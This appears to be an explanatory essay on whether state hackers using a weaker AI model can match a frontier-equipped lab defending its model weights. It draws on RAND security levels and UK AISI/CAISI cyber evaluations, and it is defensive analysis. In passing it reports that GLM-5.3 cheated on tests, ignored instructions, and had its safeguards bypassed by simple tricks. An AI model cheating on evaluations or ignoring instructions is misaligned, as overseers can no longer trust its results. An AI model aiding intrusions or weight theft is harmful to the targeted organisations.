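# Can elite state hackers make up for a weaker AI model with expertise, computing power and custom tools?

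## The claim and the two sides it compares

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spend large sums training these models. Training produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so state operators, meaning hackers who work for a government or under its direction, have good reason to try to steal them.

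AI labs can use their newest model to find flaws in their own systems, fix them and look for intruders months before anyone else has a model as good. They hope this head start will keep even the best state hackers from getting the weights. One objection is that attackers have more than a model. Suppose a lab guards its weights with the strongest model in the world, and a state team attacks with a model some months behind, but also has hundreds of skilled people, a great deal of computing power and custom software. Does the difference between the two models decide the outcome?

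### What a thief gets

The standard treatment of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It singled out the weights because they combine everything that makes a frontier model hard to build: computing power, training data and research. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model has to pay for all of that again, while someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (its internal layout, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long).

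A government has more at stake than the money saved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could erase years of a rival's technological lead. Many of a model's safeguards are also in its weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on a version that refuses no requests. None of this applies to an open-weight model, because anyone may download, run and modify its weights.

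### RAND's scales

RAND sorts attacks into operational capacity (OC) categories by the resources behind them, and matches each category with a security level (SL) meant to withstand those attacks.

| Step | Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | What the matching security level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwart them |
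| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwart most of them |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Likely thwart them |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Likely thwart most of them |
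| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

RAND's OC4 and OC5 teams include specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations as well as hackers, and RAND credits OC5 teams with expertise years ahead of anything public. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted both scales unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extended the framework from weights to research know-how. RAND did not intend its security levels as a formal standard, but the top one is becoming one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites RAND's report alongside American rules for classified facilities and for shielding against stray electromagnetic signals. In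 2024 RAND thought that sufficient security would require much more investment than the labs were on course to make.

RAND also interviewed 32 experts and scored 38 methods of getting closer to a company's weights. One method is to find and exploit a single zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. RAND gave OC4 and OC5 operations a better than 80 percent chance of doing this, against 20 to 40 percent for a lone professional at OC2. These scores are not forecasts of theft, because the imagined victim was an average tech company with basic defences, and any step that brought the attacker nearer to the weights counted as success. The experts also disagreed far more about OC4 and OC5 than about lesser attackers. Still, the scores rest largely on a record of attacks that people carried out, and they imply that state teams can already break into ordinary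 companies without help from a frontier model. Several of the 38 methods, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, involve little hacking, so a gap between two models makes little difference to them.

RAND also points out that states reuse what they build. In its example, a newcomer might have to spend $500,000 on a way to run code through the Chrome browser, while an agency that keeps such exploits in stock pays much less for each extra operation. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public, so the known cases are a poor sample of what the best teams do.

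### The stages of an intrusion

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, divides an attack into seven stages, using a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Five stages are enough to describe the theft of weights. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what software the target runs and who works there. In initial access, the attacker gains a first foothold through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in an internet-facing machine. In exploitation, the attacker uses an exploit, which is code or a method that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. Attackers often need one exploit to get in and more once they are inside. They then move through the network from the first machine to the ones that hold the weights. In the last stage, they steal the weights, which requires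 getting terabytes of data out without anyone stopping the transfer.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose to estimate how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage of an attack takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They look for bottlenecks, the stages where the attacker struggles and the defender has the best chance to break the attack. An AI model helps the attacker most where it makes a bottleneck easy to get through.

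The division between offline and live work matters even more for the question of a weaker model. Offline work happens on the attacker's own machines, while live work happens on a network where the defender may be watching. The security researcher Sean Heelan made this distinction in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* after running an experiment with agents, which are models that act in steps, using tools and reading the results with little or no human input. He built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had them write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. They produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios. The hardest one took GPT-5.2 about three hours and 50 million tokens, and the successful run cost about $50.

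Exploit writing suits repeated automated attempts because a program can check each result. In one scenario, the exploit had to make QuickJS start another program and open a network connection, which QuickJS cannot normally do. If the connection arrived, the exploit worked. A failed attempt uses only tokens, so an attacker can keep trying until the token budget runs out. Heelan puts initial access, movement within a network, staying inside and stealing data in a different group, because one wrong action on a live network may get the attacker detected and thrown out, and no amount of searching beforehand removes that risk. He acknowledges that his experiment provides less evidence about these tasks.

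MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, likewise notes that much exploit development takes place where the target cannot see it, so defenders have to focus on detecting exploits when they are used. Hackers can also train out of the target's sight. MITRE records that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, hosted and attended formal courses on foreign network equipment, including Cisco's training academy.

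The line is unclear in places. Reconnaissance includes both reading public documents and probing real machines. Attackers can rehearse movement on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice, but the rehearsal is only as good as their knowledge of the real network. Offline search requires a copy of the target's software, which anyone can download for QuickJS but not for a lab's in-house code. The security company XBOW tested models on live websites and found that access to the running site mattered more than access to its source code, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. For software of that kind, attackers have to do some of the search for flaws where the defender can see it.

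### Four inputs to an attack

The objection treats the power of an attack as the product of four inputs, only one of which is the model. The model gap is the difference in capability between the defender's best model and the attacker's. Researchers express it in months of progress or in test results. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found, for example, that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated corporate network as Opus 4.5, an American model less than seven months older.

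People are the second input. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that most current AI systems, not only the frontier ones, can carry out attacks automatically, and that all of them do better when skilled people use them. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person or team performs with AI than without it.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, as opposed to training it. With more of it, a team can make more attempts, make longer attempts or run more agents at once. Tooling is everything else the team builds, most importantly the scaffold (or harness), which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, a work plan and checks on its results. Tooling doesn't have to involve AI. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) describes QScan, a scanning platform that a Chinese contractor group built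 for mass reconnaissance years before anyone gave such work to agents.

These inputs are not independent. The objection usually relies on the state's scarce experts, but strong models may make expertise widely available, which would weaken it. Thomas Ptacek argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that models can supply elite attention for almost no money, since they already know the established classes of bug and have broad knowledge of how large programs fit together. Heelan expects a group's capacity to depend on how many tokens it can use over time, and no longer on how many hackers it employs. Irregular, a security company, is more guarded in *Offense at Scale*, arguing that models do not replace the attacker but that the lack of a specialist may no longer stall progress. If that is right, a thousand experts give a state less of a private advantage than they did in 2024, and its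 money, which buys compute, might count for more.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that a good team can make up for a weaker model may mean quite different things.

The boldest version of the claim is that, with enough people, compute and tooling, a weaker model can achieve whatever a stronger one would at every stage of an intrusion. Good evidence for this would be a team with an older model that completes intrusions on a live, defended network as often as a comparable team with the newest model, along with a record of what the extra people, compute and tools cost. This version would be false if the team with the weaker model stalled at even one necessary stage, no matter what it added, while a team with a stronger model got through.

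Replacement by stage is the more modest claim that the other inputs can substitute for model quality in some parts of an attack, most plausibly in offline exploit search, but not in others. Some support comes from Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, who told CyberScoop that users can afford to run cheaper models for longer, and that these models then overtake the frontier one. But he added that this had not worked half a year earlier, when an open model on a long task "would just get lost". Heelan likewise says that extra tokens help only above some baseline of ability. If the claim is right, extra compute should close the gap on exploit writing but not on live networks. A gap of equal size everywhere, or one that is widest offline, would count against it. The UK AISI did find a larger gap on its ranges than on narrow tasks, though it treats the range results as weaker evidence because they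 cover fewer cases.

How much attackers gain by making up for a weaker model at individual stages of an intrusion depends on the stage they still find hardest. In a hypothetical intrusion with five stages and a 90 percent chance of success at each, the team succeeds about 59 percent of the time. If the chance at one stage drops to 10 percent, the overall chance falls below 7 percent, even with the other four still at 90 percent. This calculation understates real attackers' chances, because they can retreat and try another route. But it shows why attackers using a weaker model that writes excellent exploits may still fail to get in.

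The small-margin version of the claim is that people, money and tools matter so much that the model adds little. Trials in which experts do about as well without AI as with it would support this, as would real intrusions that relied on old flaws and stolen passwords. Large uplift for experts would refute it. This version also has different consequences from full replacement. If the model adds little, keeping strong models away from foreign states does little to protect the weights, and a lab should perhaps also expect less from its own model.

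### The case for the stronger model

Defenders of the labs' hope can reply that no amount of expertise, computing power or custom tools can make up for some abilities a weaker model lacks. More attempts help only when each attempt has some chance of working. Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos Preview as close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws, and if a later model surpasses them, hiring more researchers will not match it. How exceptional Mythos is remains in dispute. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* points out that the security firm Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models.

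The lab also has its own security experts, a great deal of compute and its own tools, so a state has to exceed the lab in these by enough to make up for its weaker model. Comparisons that give only the attacker a skilled team are lopsided, and so are many tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden string, test only offence and so leave out whatever boost AI gives to defenders. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favour defence overall because it is good at detection and struggles with deception. That would hurt an attacker most on the live network, where the work depends on not looking like an intruder.

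A defender, by contrast, has more to protect. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, warns that the cost of running the best models may stop defenders from using them across everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. The warning applies less to model weights than to most assets, since a lab can keep weights on a few central servers and restrict how anyone reads them.

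Defenders may also do well without the best model, as experts told Axios in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). That would make the lab's head start less valuable without strengthening the state's position. But the article is about small and medium-sized businesses that cannot count on access to frontier models, and few of them will ever face an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars behind it.

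## How far the best Chinese models trail in official hacking tests

The size of the model gap depends on the best model that attackers can run. A Chinese state team can run at least the strongest Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, with no AI company monitoring its use. State operators have also used American models covertly, but to do so they have to get past the makers' safeguards. Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test how well such models hack. In the summer of 2026 they published results for three Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (Zhipu in China) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

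### Four to seven months

The broadest comparison is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. UK AISI gave each model 70 self-contained tasks in areas such as cryptography, breaking into websites, finding and exploiting flaws, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen tasks need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 call for three to ten years, and eight call for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

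GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best closed models (those with private weights) four months earlier. It matched them at all four difficulty levels, including on the expert tasks, though eight tasks is a small sample. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both did worse on a longer operation. UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps in a fixed order, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.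 V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not the best hacking model even when it was new. UK AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's gap on the range, which must exceed seven months.

UK AISI could not tell why models stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of what it was doing during a long operation. A state team could get past the first problem by having a specialist complete the hard step and hand the work back to the model. The second would require better software around the model or a person watching it all the time.

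Open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap in months has narrowed. The American tests of GLM-5.2 support the British findings. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

### What a month is worth

The significance of a four-month gap depends on how fast the best models improve. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeds 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

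At that rate, if the follower lags by *m* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long. Four months gives a factor of about 1.8 and seven months a factor of about 2.8. If the best closed model can reliably finish tasks that take an expert three hours, a model four to seven months behind would manage tasks of about 65 to 100 minutes. The factors rise to 2.0 and 3.4 with a doubling time of four months, which UK AISI calculated from the results of the research non-profit METR on software tasks.

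The gap may also have narrowed less since 2025 than it seems. If capability doubled every 4.7 months throughout, the old lag of 6 to 10 months meant a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, and the Chinese models have narrowed the gap considerably. But in November 2025 UK AISI still estimated the doubling time at eight months. At that pace, the old lag meant a factor of only 1.7 to 2.4, no larger than the gap of summer 2026, so the Chinese models would have shortened their lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability.

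All of this assumes a smooth trend, but in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored well above it. The suite's longest tasks take an expert 8 to 12 hours, and there are only six of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, so UK AISI could no longer measure the upper end of its time horizon. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from February. It was therefore further behind the frontier than the formula gives, but these tasks are too easy to show by how much. UK AISI warned that a four-month lag behind the February models does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

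### Kimi K3 and the finished exploit

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which let the two institutes compare a Chinese model with the frontier after the jump. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. The table also includes two exact percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which covers the same tests.

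| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On the range, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is firmer evidence of a gap.

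Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can build an exploit. All 41 flaws are recent ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The score depends on how far the model gets. At the lowest levels, it has to make V8 run the faulty code and then crash. A crash proves that the flaw is real, but does little for an attacker beyond closing a browser tab. At higher levels, the model has to read and change memory that a web page should never be able to touch. It can then use that access to try to hijack the control flow, which means choosing the instructions that the program carries out next. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target.

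An attacker who wants to get into a network needs an exploit that reaches the test's top level, because a partial one may contain most of the work and still give no access. (In Chrome, the attacker usually needs another exploit as well, because the browser runs web code in a restricted process.) Kimi K3 never reached the top level in 41 tasks, which suggests a true success rate below about 7 percent, compared with nearly half for the best American models. However, the test measures only what the model can do alone. A state agency employs people who can finish exploits, and a model that reaches the middle levels might save them weeks of work.

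The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 was four months behind at every level of skill. On the range, it was nearly seven months behind, and Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far as the best American models. On finished exploits, both Chinese models scored zero. Percentages from different tests do not share a scale, but a score of zero against 20 of 41 is hard to explain by scoring differences. These results fit poorly with the idea that a weaker model can catch up offline and falls behind mainly on live networks, because exploit writing is the clearest case of offline work and was where the Chinese models trailed most in July.

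CAISI also puts models on a single scale, using a method inspired by Item Response Theory, a technique from exam design that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. On this scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Chinese models have improved on this measure since early 2025 but have stayed below the American trend throughout. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone, the test on which Chinese models looked weakest.

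The security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model's remaining gap lies less in knowledge of hacking than in the reliability to keep a long operation coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a result. The company privately tested Kimi K3 on three sets of problems. The model did well on bounded technical tasks, including some in browser exploitation, and was good at adapting published exploit techniques to new conditions. It also became the first open-weight model with a confirmed solution on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. On FrontierCyber, which tests the ability to find new flaws in real software, it made progress but did not demonstrate a working attack. A lack of reliability over long operations would explain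 both the range results and the partial progress on the ladder, since a browser exploit is itself a long chain of dependent steps.

The Decoder suggests that another cause of the gap is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so answers collected from Fable would include a lot of programming but very little exploit writing. A model trained on them might look close to the frontier overall but lag in hacking. If that is the cause, a developer can try to make up for the weakness with its own training data on hacking.

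### How the tests tilt the comparison

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. That judgement assumes ordinary tuning. A state team could retrain the model and write its own scaffold for one target, and nobody has published an official test of a Chinese model with that kind of support.

The token limits, by contrast, make the gap look smaller. According to UK AISI, newer models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a cap limits the leading models more than the trailing ones. When UK AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the Chinese models still matched the same closed models as before. This gives some support to the estimate of the gap in months, but it doesn't show how far a very large budget would take a weaker model.

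For the Kimi K3 test, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which block dangerous requests in the public versions. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with an American model, but it is the right one for a lab guarding its weights, because the lab can run its own model without the filters.

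The most serious omission from these tests is a defender. In "The Last Ones", nobody watches the network, no security software runs on it, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the final goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone directs it and gives it a foothold. Real defences could widen the gap, because a model that takes more wrong turns gives the defender more chances to notice it. They could also shrink the gap if they stopped both models at the same early step. UK AISI has said that it is adding active defences to its test ranges, but until it reports results, the figures for long operations cover only networks without them.

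### From July to December

The July results were soon out of date. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. On CyberGym, a test that centres on known flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. Z.ai and several Chinese universities and security companies used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects.

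GLM-5.3 has the same base of 700 billion parameters (weights) as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company attributes the whole improvement to further training. Z.ai used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and gets rewards for success. Exploit writing suits this method because a program can check each result. The zeros in July therefore did not prove that the models had reached their limit. Two months of further training greatly improved one of the two models, and a state with enough computing power could continue the training from the published weights.

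Others found the same leap. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranks it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. It came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, according to the title of Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for limits on the release of such models, so it has reasons to stress the danger,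 but its finding agrees with those of two governments. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the lag on exploits, where Chinese models had looked furthest behind, was down to a little over four months.

A test on a current browser supports this. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) of the research group Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws behind them. The model built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. As on ExploitBench, it did not have to discover the flaws, but unlike Kimi K3 in that test, it produced complete exploits.

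Progress on long operations was slower. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a handicap on a live network. Its scores are also harder to trust if, as the headline of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says, it cheated. By the autumn, the order of July had partly reversed. Open-weight models had improved most at producing finished exploits, and sustained operations had become the more persistent weakness. This fits the idea of replacement by stage much better than the July results did.

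*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives the most recent estimate in months: GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in general AI capability since January 2026, so the Chinese models seem to trail further in hacking than in most other areas. UK AISI had earlier estimated a hacking gap of 4 to 7 months, but the two groups used different tests, so the newer estimate is not evidence that the gap has grown. It also doesn't support the view that the gap is about to close.

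Unlike Z.ai, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. General improvements between the two versions therefore raised the score far more than the removal lowered it. Hacking ability evidently comes in large part from skill at programming and at long tasks, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot also planned from the start to publish the model's weights, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026). Anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing material back in, and a state agency with its own archive of exploits has better material for this than most.

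### Models that nobody outside has tested

The 90.5 percent score belongs to a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was never released publicly. More generally, both sides in the contest over model weights may use models that appear in no public comparison.

American labs have their models for some time before anyone outside can use them, and Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. A model can also improve between versions. UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which became the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI reasons that the general gap is probably larger than it looks, because closed labs' best models are missing from the comparison. A lab that defends itself with an internal model may have a longer lead than any of the figures above.

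There is less evidence on the Chinese side. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it released the weights, and a government could have asked for access in that time or earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of its November report on Chinese AI to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the Chinese military. If the maker of the best open-weight hacking model works with military hackers, those hackers may well have versions with more training in attacks and no safeguards.

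There are also reasons to doubt that China has a secret model far beyond its public ones. The same House Homeland Security Committee report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which works only for capabilities that outsiders can see in those models. China is also limited by computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10 percent, compared with 72 percent for the United States. China could still have a smaller secret model trained heavily in hacking alone, and GLM-5.3 suggests that such training can achieve a great deal in two months.

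Public tests therefore show the minimum capability available to each side, but they don't limit how large or small the gap between them could be. A state team has at least GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a leading lab has at least its best released model. The true gap might be a few months if the state has a private specialised model, or most of a year or longer if the lab's internal model is well ahead of the one it sells.

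## Whether more computing power makes up for a weaker model

Official tests stop each model after a fixed number of tokens. A state team can run its model past that limit, so the model may get further than it did in the tests.

A longer run gives an agent time to explore, notice mistakes and fix them. The team can also make repeated attempts, one after another or with many agents in parallel, and keep whichever one works. Before the attack, the team can use computing power to have the model practise on similar problems, then improve its instructions, its scaffold or even its weights. Changing the weights is strictly speaking training, but it can take little enough computing power to fit in the same budget.

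### Longer runs

Until late 2025, longer runs achieved little, because most models lost track of their work or could not recover from a failure. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, showed that this had changed. UK AISI and Irregular each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private hacking tasks and allowed far longer runs than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round of acting and reading the result. Both also condensed the record of earlier work so a model could continue after filling its working memory.

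Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 71 of these tasks and found that all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

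A team with a weaker model can use more computing power to catch up only if teams with stronger models don't do the same. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. UK AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measures this in time horizons at 80 percent reliability. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14. The weaker model with the higher limit therefore beat the stronger ones with the lower limit. But when both had 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon was 3.5 times as long, up from three times with 2.5 million.

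These figures allow a rough estimate of how many more tokens a weaker model would need to make up for a lag in months. Twenty times the tokens made the weaker model's horizon six times as long. On UK AISI's earlier trend, horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 in seven months. The weaker model could make up that difference with about six times the tokens, if each doubling of tokens lengthened its horizon by the same proportion. However, that trend came from tests with 2.5 million tokens, and UK AISI found it about 60 percent steeper with 50 million. On the steeper trend, horizons grow by a factor of about five in seven months, and making up the difference would take about 16 times the tokens.

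The number of extra tokens a weaker model needs rises steeply with the gap it has to close. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That is 25 times the tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If this model trails another by 25 points, it needs 25 times the tokens to catch up. A 10-point gap takes only 3.6 times the tokens, but a 50-point gap takes 625 times, which is 1.25 billion tokens per attempt when starting from 2 million. That is far outside the range UK AISI tested. One recent model made use of up to a billion tokens on an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, but earlier models could not make the same progress.

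Extra tokens also stop helping at some point. No model completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, but larger budgets weren't always enough. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well short of the goal before it reached the limit of 100 million, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. GLM-5.2 stalled on the same range after step 11. UK AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) fell at first as budgets grew and then rose again. It rose because the extra tokens went into runs where the model had already made a fatal error or met a problem it couldn't solve.

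### Repeated attempts

Once a run has gone wrong, starting again is often better than continuing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance of one success | Chance of one success in 22 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | Almost 100% |
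| 10% | 22 | 90% |
| 1% | 230 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2% |
| 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

Repeated attempts can make up for a weak model if its success rate isn't too low. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that chance falls to about 2 percent, and raising it to 90 percent would take 2,302 attempts, which a rich attacker may be able to pay for.

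Public tests rarely show which row of the table a model belongs in. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on finished browser exploits. Its true success rate could be zero, or it could be almost 7 percent, which is high enough that 32 attempts would probably produce an exploit. An average score also doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help. A model that scores 10 percent may have a one in ten chance at each task, or it may always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, in which case more attempts would gain nothing.

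McFadyen and colleagues distinguish reach, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five attempts, from reliability, how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models improved on both in hacking tasks, with the largest gains on the harder tasks. Running a model repeatedly makes up well for low reliability but poorly for limited reach.

How a team divides its tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. They made this comparison only on tasks other than hacking. The closest to hacking was TerminalBench, where models do technical work through a computer's command line. Ten shorter runs raised the success rate there from 66 to 72 percent, but only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from the split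 on all five benchmarks. Splitting the budget may therefore help a weaker model more than a stronger one, the reverse of the pattern for longer runs.

### A cheap model with a bigger budget

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and then calculated how each model would have done if stopped at $0.80. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, released alongside V4-Pro, solved 76.1 percent of the challenges with the lower limit and 86.4 percent with the higher one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent and hardly benefited from the extra money because it had solved most challenges early. The larger budget closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

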